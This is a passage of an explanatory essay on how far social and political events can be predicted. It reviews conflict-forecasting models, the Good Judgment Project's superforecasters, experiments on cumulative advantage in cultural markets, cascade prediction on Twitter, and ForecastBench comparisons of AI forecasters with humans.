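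Models do better in other comparisons. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares an earlier VIEWS model and a new neural network, HydraNet, with a rule that predicts no change. Both models do much better than the rule on nearly every measure, though the rule remains competitive on the Brier score. These findings conflict less than they seem to because, as with evictions, a model can identify the more dangerous places and still be poor at predicting where or when violence will break out.

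HydraNet uses only the location and timing of past violence, yet it ranks places by risk more accurately than the VIEWS model, which also uses political and economic data. The record of past violence apparently contains most of the information that current models can use to predict future violence. Political and economic conditions may still cause wars, but they change too slowly to help much in predicting the month a war will start.

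It is uncertain how far ahead such models can forecast reliably. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) presents a model that matches recent patterns of violence to earlier ones. Its designers tested it six months ahead because they judged, without measuring the limit, that 12 months was probably too far for reliable prediction.

The models also have trouble predicting how deadly existing wars will be. In late 2025, VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, although its data already showed 59,600 for 2025. It forecast 4,300 in Sudan, compared with about 7,200 by that point in 2025. PRIO (2025) notes that the forecasts allow for a possible end to the war in Ukraine, but also tend to be too low.

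None of these models has data on what the people who start wars intend to do. In the Dutch fertility contest, the most useful information was whether people planned to have a child, and a government's plan to attack may be just as useful for predicting war. But governments hide such plans and can change them at the last moment. Spies or intercepted messages might reveal a well-kept secret that better analysis of the public record would not, but they can't reveal a plan that leaders have not yet made.

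## Tournaments that select and train skilled forecasters

Tetlock's experts struggled to beat simple rules, but his study could not show how much better they might have done with other methods. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament to find out how far political forecasting could improve. Five university-based teams recruited volunteers, asked them for probabilities and competed to produce the most accurate combined forecast. The tournament had more than 500 questions (Satopää 2023, *Bias, Information, Noise*) and more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock 2016, *Superforecasting*). The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the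 second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

### Questions and experiments

Typical questions were whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Others concerned bond yields, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. Each question had a deadline and an answer that everyone could check. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10 and 90 per cent. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time until the question closed.

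*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the project also ran on its volunteers. In the first year, the project randomly assigned about 1,600 people to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from the base rate of similar events, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts, and others joined teams of up to 25 people who shared news and criticized each other's reasoning on a website. Because the assignment was random, differences in accuracy between the groups were very probably due to the training and the teams.

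In the second year, the project put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, 60 people, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. They were not assigned at random, so their results combine the effects of ability, skilled teammates and the motivation that came with the title.

### How much each method helped

All scores below use the modern Brier scale, so they are half the tournament's own figures. The table shows accuracy 30 days before the outcome became known, as Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) calculated it in *Bias, Information, Noise*. The rows use different sets of questions, so they do not form a single sequence.

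| Change | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Training, for teams | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Joining a team, for untrained people | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Joining a team, for trained people | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Superforecaster team instead of an ordinary trained team | 0.14 | 0.08 |

About a fifth of these questions ended in a change from the status quo. Someone who gave every change a 20 per cent chance would therefore have scored 0.16. Untrained people working alone did worse. The superforecasters scored 0.08, which corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.5.

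The project then combined its volunteers' forecasts. Its best algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the average away from 50 per cent. The last step helps because forecasters may have different evidence, and averaging their forecasts does not combine its full strength. Suppose two people start from even odds and each has an independent piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70 per cent. Their average is 70 per cent, but someone with both pieces of evidence should forecast 84 per cent.

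In Kokotajlo's figures for the second year, a forecaster in the middle of the field scored about 0.16, while the combined forecast scored about 0.07, close to the best individual's score. The algorithm needed the forecasters' records, but nobody had to predict which forecaster would come first.

### Did the skill last?

Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Some people will do very well in any large contest by luck, but luck does not carry over to the next year. If the first year's scores had been due to chance alone, only about one of the 60 superforecasters would have stayed in the top 2 per cent.

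That figure probably overstates how much of the skill was there from the start. In the second year, superforecasters averaged 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and they answered more questions. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) concludes that the project partly discovered superforecasters and partly created them.

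Better evidence comes from the full group of forecasters, most of whom never joined an elite team. Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next. Some of this may reflect lasting differences in training and teamwork, but personal qualities mattered too. Tetlock (2015) reports in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that people with greater cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness made better forecasts. Lasting differences in accuracy mean that political events contain patterns that most people miss but some can find.

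### Superforecasters and secret intelligence

Accounts of the tournament often say that superforecasters beat professional analysts who could read secret intelligence. The claim goes back to a 2013 Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*. It cited an unnamed participant in the project, who said the top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average analyst with access to intercepted messages.

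The public evidence is narrower. In 2010 the intelligence agencies set up a prediction market on their classified network. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a probability. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimates that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there. An IARPA study found that the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm was 34.7 per cent more accurate than this market on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014.

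Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the project's commercial successor, accept that this does not establish the popular claim. The algorithm drew on ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, and there are no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The newspaper column can't have been based on the study, because fewer than a fifth of the study's questions had closed when the column appeared.

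Much of the gap came from the way each side combined its forecasts. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022). A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The best algorithm for combining the forecasts reduced the error of a simple average by more than a third on these questions. That algorithm was chosen after the results were known, but several others came within 2 per cent of it.

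It is also unclear how typical the analysts were. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) suggests that the market may have attracted analysts who were unusually good at forecasting. But some may have traded on subjects far outside their expertise.

When both groups used a prediction market, outsiders with public information forecast about as accurately as insiders with access to secret information. The secret information may have had little relevance to these questions, or the analysts may have used it badly.

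### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues developed a model to find out why training, teams and selection worked. They illustrate it with a forecaster who estimates the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. With no other information, she always says 25 per cent, which gives her an average Brier score of 0.19. The model distinguishes three things that could change her forecasts.

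If she learns the first toss, she says either 0 or 50 per cent, and her score improves to 0.125 because she has gained information. Suppose instead that someone tells her the result of an unrelated toss and she mistakes it for the first one. She again says 0 or 50 per cent, but her score worsens to 0.25. The variation in her forecasts is noise, because it has nothing to do with the outcome. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, she says 36 per cent and scores 0.20. That error is bias, because it always goes in the same direction.

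For real events, the model adds up all the relevant signals, past and future, into a number $Z^*$, and the event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. The forecaster sees only some of the signals and may misread them, which gives her a different number, $Z$. Then

$$\text{bias} = E[Z] - E[Z^*], \qquad \text{information} = \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*), \qquad \text{noise} = \text{Var}(Z) - \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

The model scales $Z^*$ to have a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would allow perfect foresight. Because she does not know about her own bias and noise, she takes $Z$ at face value and states the probability

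$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is her information and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One forecast can't reveal which kind of error a person has made, but forecasts by many people on many questions can.

Satopää and colleagues found that lower noise accounted for more than 80 per cent of the improvement from training, and for roughly half of the improvement from teams and from selection. This was surprising because the project had designed the training to correct biases. They concluded that superforecasters succeeded more through discipline than through unusually perceptive readings of the news.

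### How much room is left

Noise matters for the limits of prediction because a forecaster can remove it without learning anything new about the world. Noise and bias are both learning error, in the terms used earlier. Once they are gone, a forecaster can improve only by getting more information, including a better understanding of the available evidence.

The table gives the model's estimates for two groups. Its last two columns come from putting those estimates into the model's formula for the expected Brier score.

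| Group | Bias | Information | Noise | Expected score | Expected score without bias or noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

On these figures, untrained individuals could have become about as accurate as superforecasters using only the information they already had. The poor scores of ordinary forecasters are therefore very weak evidence of how predictable the events were. Superforecasters had much less to gain from removing all bias and noise, which would have lowered their expected score by only about a quarter.

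This is a rough calculation. The expected scores are higher than the actual scores of 0.19 and 0.08, so the model does not fit the data exactly. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise term might include systematic errors the model leaves out, though their tests suggest this is not a large problem.

For a typical comparison group, they attribute about half of the possible improvement to reducing noise, a quarter to reducing bias and a quarter to gaining information. These shares are for a forecaster who ends up knowing everything, and they are averaged over the orders in which the three could improve. The order matters for someone who can't know everything. If untrained individuals eliminated their noise and bias first, more than half of their expected error would remain.

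*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that aggregation algorithms have generally not made superforecasters much more accurate, as one would expect if their forecasts had little noise left to remove.

This evidence doesn't show that superforecasters are as accurate as anyone could be. They had nearly twice as much information as untrained individuals, mostly from the same public sources, and a superintelligence that read far more and understood it better might gain still more. However, the model counts both signals the forecaster overlooked and signals that don't exist yet as missing information, so it can't show how much of the remaining error a better reader could remove. Mellers and colleagues likewise wrote that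 no one knows how close forecasters are to the best possible accuracy.

### Accuracy and the forecast horizon

Every group became more accurate as the deadline approached. Mellers and colleagues reported the Brier scores in the table, which are from the second year and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
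| Trained individuals | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Untrained teams | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Trained teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in the first week a question was open than untrained individuals were in the last week. Kokotajlo quotes a similar result from a book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, who report that over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. On questions like these, skill improved accuracy more than an extra six months of news did.

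The comparison is impressive, but it probably rests on a small part of the tournament. Questions in the first two years were open for an average of 102 days, so at most about a third can have been open for 300 days, and the true share was probably much lower. The comparison is also between two groups at different distances from the outcome, so it does not show that superforecasters stayed as accurate further from the outcome. Their error in the first week was more than three times their error in the last week.

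Some of the improvement in forecasts near a deadline requires no skill, because less time is left for anything to happen. In September 2011 the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, the base rate for such a period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. If the daily risk was constant, the chance of a confrontation in the remaining time had fallen to about 4 per cent by 11 December. That day a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained individuals. The teams may still have reasoned well, since events with a 4 per cent chance sometimes happen.

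Satopää and colleagues traced the effects of training, teams and selection over the last 60 days before each outcome. All three made a bigger difference 60 days ahead than one day ahead. These effects cannot keep growing as forecasts reach further ahead, because at some point current events hold no clues and the best anyone can do is know the base rate.

### Beyond a year or two

The tournament provides almost no evidence on where that point lies, because even the longest questions in its first two years closed after about 14 months. To Kokotajlo, geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected are one of the few direct tests of longer horizons, but the people who made them weren't selected for their tournament records, so we don't know how well superforecasters would do that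 far ahead.

The tournament shows that the accuracy of Tetlock's earlier experts was a poor guide to what people can achieve. The two groups' scores are not directly comparable, because the experts often had to predict several years ahead. But within the tournament, people answering the same questions did better after less than an hour of training, and better still in teams. They also received regular scores, which political experts rarely get. It would have been a mistake to treat the accuracy of untrained forecasters as the limit of political prediction, and it could also be a mistake to treat the accuracy of superforecasters that way.

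Results on short-term, well-defined questions are still weak evidence for claims about distant or open-ended ones. Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals why the intelligence agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasts. In 56 per cent of the interviews, the reasons included analysts' and decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities. One possible explanation is that an accurate forecast can be too narrow to help with an important decision. A tournament can score a forecast of whether Serbia will become a candidate for EU membership by December. A government deciding whether to support Serbia's membership would also want to know how the Balkans would change over the next 30 years, including in ways that nobody had thought to ask about.

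## Experiments and simulations on popularity

A forecasting record cannot show what else might have happened, because events happen only once. When tournament forecasters gave a lethal clash at sea a 4 per cent chance and it happened, nobody could rerun events from the autumn of 2011 to see how often it would happen again. Researchers can, however, run a small artificial society many times from the same starting point. If the outcomes differ, no forecast based on that starting point can be right every time.

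Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, used pop songs to study why hit songs, books and films are many times more successful than average, yet experts routinely fail to predict them. For example, eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book.

### Eight parallel music markets

Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, visited a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to as many as they liked, rated each one they heard, and could then download it for free. The site randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.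 A song's share of downloads in the independent group was the measure of its quality, meaning its appeal to these listeners when they could not see others' choices.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, each world's songs appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

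To measure inequality, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. They defined the unpredictability of a song as the average difference in its market share across all pairs of worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is song $i$'s share of downloads in world $j$, and 28 is the number of pairs among eight worlds. If a song took 2 per cent of downloads in one world and 8 per cent in another, the difference would be 6 percentage points. A forecaster who knew only what the two worlds had in common would have to make the same forecast for both, so the forecast would be off by at least 3 points in at least one of them.

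The table gives figures from a later article on the experiment, Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*.

| | Random grid | List sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
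| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |

In both runs, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Songs' shares also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

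Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher with the sorted list, though Salganik and Watts note that this difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Sorting the list strengthened social influence, but it also had a separate effect, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later experiments that separated the two effects. In one, a song or story's position mattered twice as much as information about its popularity.

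Salganik and colleagues conclude that such markets have "inherent limits on the predictability of outcomes", however much skill or information a forecaster has. This holds for any information about the songs and the audience as a whole. A forecaster who knew who would enter each world, in what order, and what each person liked might have done much better, but nobody could have known this before the launch because the site assigned visitors to worlds at random as they arrived.

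### How early luck grows

In a simple model, small accidents can produce large differences. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new visitor downloads one of them with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. The first visitor is equally likely to choose either. If she chooses song A, it has two of the three downloads, so the next visitor chooses it with a probability of two-thirds. The chance that A gets both new downloads is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one-third. The chances that it gets neither or exactly one are also one-third each.

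This pattern continues, and after 100 visitors, A is as likely to have gained 90 downloads as 50. If the visitors had ignored each other and chosen at random, a result as lopsided as 90 to 10 would almost never happen. Each new download is a smaller fraction of the total, so the shares settle down and the first few dozen choices largely decide the outcome. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage. Knowing everything about the two songs would not help anyone predict the winner, because the songs are equally good.

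### Whether quality wins in the end

Real listeners copy each other less faithfully than this. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) argues that most markets of this kind eventually correct their early mistakes. In its example, only 15 per cent of people would choose an option on their own, but 95 per cent of the first group happen to choose it. If the members of a second group of the same size weigh popularity and their own taste equally, 55 per cent of them will choose it. Its overall share then falls to 75 per cent, so 45 per cent of the third group choose it, and its lead keeps shrinking.

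More generally, suppose people give popularity a weight of $w$:

$$P(\text{choose A}) = w x + (1-w) q$$

Here $x$ is A's share so far and $q$ is the share it would have if everyone chose independently. If $w$ is below 1, the next person's probability of choosing A is closer to $q$ than $x$ is, so on average the share moves towards $q$. In this model, the effects of luck are permanent only if people ignore their own taste completely ($w = 1$).

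The music market data partly support van de Rijt. When he split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half, the later downloads matched the songs' quality ranking more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. He then ran an experiment in which 5,068 people chose between pairs of items such as wallpapers, song fragments and environmental proposals. He gave the less appealing option in each pair about 93 per cent of the initial votes. The more appealing option eventually overtook it in all seven pairs.

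In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity rankings partway through the experiment, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. They found that most songs' false popularity or unpopularity became real over time, but the best songs recovered. Van de Rijt found that better songs were regaining popularity when the experiment ended.

But correction can be very slow. In the formula above, the expected gap between A's share and $q$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-(1-w)}$, where $n$ is the number of choices so far. If $w$ is 0.5, reducing the gap to a tenth takes 100 times as many choices. If $w$ is 0.9, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many, and most songs would be forgotten long before then.

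Van de Rijt's result also concerns how songs rank, not how much each one sells. He does not dispute that the songs' market shares varied between worlds. Knowing that a song will probably outsell a worse one gives a record company little help in predicting whether the song will sell ten thousand copies or a million.

Correction also requires people to come across the better option. In another version of his experiment, van de Rijt showed people only the options that two earlier participants had chosen, and the inferior option stayed ahead in two of the seven pairs. Shops and radio stations restrict choice in a similar way. By contrast, *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) uses a mathematical model of the music market to show that listing songs by quality instead of downloads would make the outcome almost entirely predictable. The unpredictability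 therefore depends on both how a market presents its products and people's tendency to imitate each other.

### Replications with people and AI

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted-list version with 2,930 people who were older and more international than the original participants. Success was again more unequal and less predictable in the two new worlds than in the independent group. But it seemed more predictable than in the original worlds, perhaps because the new participants listened to twice as many songs and were less likely to miss the good ones.

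They also calculated how much knowing each song's share in the independent group would help a forecaster. Compared with predicting an equal share for every song, this reduced the error by 16 per cent in the original worlds and 38 per cent in the new ones. A good forecaster could probably do better, because these figures use the independent shares unchanged, without adjusting for the tendency of social influence to make popular songs even more popular. Results from a world with a different audience were almost useless, reducing the error by 2 per cent when predicting in one direction and increasing it by 3 per cent in the other.

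*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* mentions a supervised laboratory experiment that found no evidence of social influence. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,008 people chose drawings to improve and added their own versions. Participants who could see which drawings were popular preferred to build on those, which increased inequality and reduced diversity.

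Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, replaced the human listeners with language models. They tested 13 models using 168,480 simulated people, each with an age, gender, country and taste in music. Each simulated person chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. For every model, the worlds diverged more when the simulated people could see earlier recommendations. Models that scored higher on general capability tests tended to herd less. With a sorted list, three of the more capable models were slightly more predictable than humans.

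Unlike the human markets, the AI markets did not reliably move back towards quality. But Hashemi and colleagues caution that the tasks were too different for a direct comparison, since the people heard the songs and chose how many to try. Every simulated person in a world also used the same model, and none of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026. If the trend continues, markets of more capable AI systems might be easier to predict than markets of weaker ones, at least for simple choices like these.

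### How far posts spread on Twitter

Martin and colleagues looked for similar limits in a real network. They collected 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015, written by 51 million users and linking to 100 popular English-language websites. They tried to predict how many times other users would repost each post, using only information available before it appeared. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last week. The table shows the results for the most accurate method, which averages many decision trees.

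| Information used | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Website, subject, topic and time of the post | close to 0 |
| The same, plus how far earlier posts with the same link had spread | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | almost 0.2 |
| Facts about the user, plus how far the user's earlier posts had spread | 0.42 |
| All inputs, for posts with complete data | 0.48 |

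Even the best model explained less than half of the variance. The user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the inputs together, so Martin and colleagues attributed much of the remaining error to chance.

The model had little information about the content the posts linked to, and a system that could read each article or watch each video might have predicted more. But adding data on how far earlier posts of the same link had spread, a fairly direct measure of its appeal, hardly improved the predictions. The more serious problem, as in the Fragile Families Challenge, is that the unexplained variance could come from chance or from missing inputs.

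### A simulated network with known rules

To separate these explanations, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users with follower numbers similar to Twitter's. In each simulation, one user posts something, and everyone who shares it passes it on to each of their contacts with a fixed probability. They chose 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of contagiousness, meaning the average number of new people each sharer passes the post to. They ran every combination 1,000 times, or 8 billion simulations in total. The best possible forecast for a combination is its average result, and any remaining error is due to chance.

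When all posts were equally contagious, at a level that matched the average spread on Twitter, a forecaster with perfect knowledge reached an R-squared of 0.93, because posts differed mainly in who started them. When contagiousness varied by 15 per cent around an average of 0.2, the best possible R-squared fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the exact contagiousness of each post.

It may seem odd that more varied posts are harder to predict for someone who knows everything about them. The likely reason is that the more contagious posts spread further and much more erratically. In the simplest model of contagion, where each sharer passes a post to a random number of people with an average of $m$ below 1, the total number of people reached, $S$, has

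$$E[S] = \frac{1}{1-m}, \qquad \text{Var}(S) = \frac{m}{(1-m)^3}$$

if the random numbers follow a Poisson distribution. Raising $m$ from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the average reach from 1.25 to 5 people, but increases the variance from about 0.4 to 100. The simulated network had a few users with enormous numbers of contacts, so much smaller differences in contagiousness could have a large effect there.

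Errors in the forecaster's knowledge also reduced accuracy quickly. When all posts had a contagiousness of 0.3, R-squared fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness rose from 20 to 30 per cent. Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit on accuracy is probably close to what their Twitter model achieved. That is plausible, but nobody knows how accurately a better forecaster could estimate a real post's contagiousness. In the simulation, reducing the error from 30 to 20 per cent would raise R-squared back to 0.8.

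The limit also depends on what the researchers treat as chance, as with the simulated births in the Dutch fertility contest. In this simulation, whether each person shares a post is random, but data on real users' interests and habits might predict some of those decisions. The simulation does show that small uncertainties about individuals need not cancel out in a large network, because each person who shares a post gives others the chance to share it too.

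### Forecasts before and after release

All these limits apply to forecasts made before a song or post appears. Forecasting becomes much easier once early results are available. For example, a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total revenue. Cumulative advantage explains both facts, because early luck is hard to foresee but helps determine what comes next.

Hashemi and colleagues' analysis of the original music market found that, with the sorted list, the choices of the first 30 people in a world predicted songs' later success better than quality did. Songs' shares of downloads among those 30 people had a correlation of 0.72 with their shares among everyone who came later, while the correlation between quality and final success was only 0.56. Thirty people would typically have made about 40 downloads, whereas the measure of quality came from more than 2,000. With the random grid,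 where popularity had less influence, quality was the better guide, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.32 for the early choices. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) used the same data to develop algorithms that identify the winners very early in a market.

Early results help a shop decide how many copies to order, but they come too late to help a record company decide which band to sign. Martin and colleagues argue that most people who hope to predict success want the kind of forecast the record company needs, because they want to know how to create a hit.

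### From songs to larger decisions

The music market was artificial, and very little was at stake. *Of Songs and Men* points out that downloads were free and anonymous, and that nobody was rewarded for choosing well. People might rely more on their own judgement when more is at stake. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and the media reinforce it, and where nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the products.

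Social influence may be even stronger when the value of a choice depends on what others do. Van de Rijt mentions bank runs, in which a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to do the same. People deciding whether to join an uprising face a similar problem, since a small protest is more dangerous for each participant than a large one. Political upheavals could therefore depend even more on early accidents than hit songs do, although none of these experiments tested situations like these.

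The Twitter results come from one platform and one month. Martin and colleagues expect other social outcomes to be even less predictable, because researchers rarely have such detailed data about them. That does not follow for every outcome, because many are less unevenly distributed than reposts and spread less from person to person. Fewer than 3 per cent of the posts reached ten or more reposts, so a few extreme cases had a large effect on the score.

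Evidence of cumulative advantage outside experiments is harder to interpret, because popular things may simply be better. For example, researchers still disagree about whether past honours help basketball players win votes for the NBA All-Star game, and they cannot rerun a player's career without the early honours to find out. In *There Is Cumulative Status Bias and Status Entrenchment in NBA Awards*, Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker (2026) maintain that past honours do help, in reply to critics who had reanalysed their earlier study.

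## AI forecasters compared with people and markets

Researchers can't rerun an election as they can an artificial music market, so they judge how predictable political events are mostly from forecasters' records. Until recently the best records belonged to people, but AI systems now have records on the same kinds of question. If AI systems go on to do much better than the best people, that would show that human accuracy was not the limit on how well these events can be predicted.

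### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is the only benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. All the questions are about outcomes that nobody knows yet, so no system can have seen the answers in its training data, as the research group Epoch AI points out.

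Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and from sites such as Metaculus, where the crowd's forecast serves as the price. Forecasters see each market question's price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

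Forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions, so a raw Brier score would favour anyone who happened to get easy ones. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the market's own squared error:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (f - y)^2 - (m - y)^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $m$ is the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and $y$ is the outcome, coded 0 or 1. If the price is 60 per cent, the forecast is 80 per cent and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. A negative score means the forecast was closer to the outcome than the market price was. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty statistically from forecasters' results.

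The human score comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark, reports that 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had known outcomes by August 2026. The two types count equally, so half of the overall human score comes from the 57 market questions.

### From a human lead to parity

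In 2024, people were clearly ahead of AI systems on the ForecastBench benchmark. Superforecasters ranked first, and the median forecast of the public ranked second. By October 2025 the public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led on both types of question in April 2026. On market questions they scored 80.3, and the best AI system scored 75.8, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50 per cent scores 50.

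AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

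The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value, which is the chance of a human lead at least as large as the observed one if accuracy were equal, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either. A p-value of 0.14 is quite compatible with a small human advantage. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also warns that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

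By August the published market scores were 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. It looks as if the superforecasters got worse after April and the best AI system barely improved, but neither is true. The published score is

$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{A + C}\right)$$

where $A$ is a forecaster's average adjusted score and $C$ is the market's average squared error over all the questions so far. Dominus found that $C$ had risen by about 37 per cent in four months, to 0.077, as harder questions entered the pool. This lowered everyone's published score. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.017 throughout.

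Converting the AI scores back with the same formula gives about +0.002 for the best system in April and −0.022 for Cassi in August. The best AI system in April therefore roughly matched the market, while the best in August beat it by more than the superforecasters had. Both AI figures are uncertain, and the 95 per cent interval for Cassi's is −0.040 to −0.006, but the change is much larger than it appears from the published scores.

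### Objections to the human baseline

The strongest criticism came from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier with AI systems that keep improving. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers.

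The objection is fair, because teamwork improved accuracy considerably in the tournament experiments. However, the human score is the median of 39 people's forecasts, which removes much of the noise in individual forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that comparing one model with a crowd's median was unfair to the model. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models. The human baseline is probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster working alone and less accurate than a good team that keeps updating its forecasts.

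A more basic problem is that, as Dominus notes, the superforecasters' 57 market questions do not overlap with the AI systems' questions, of which there were up to 3,076. The two groups can be compared only by how much they beat the market price, and the superforecasters' margin in 2024 was similar to Cassi's in 2026. That shows equal skill only if the market was equally hard to beat both times. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, the same margin now takes more skill. Dominus checked one possible distortion, the mix of certain and uncertain questions, and found that correcting for it changed the superforecasters' score by less than 0.001.

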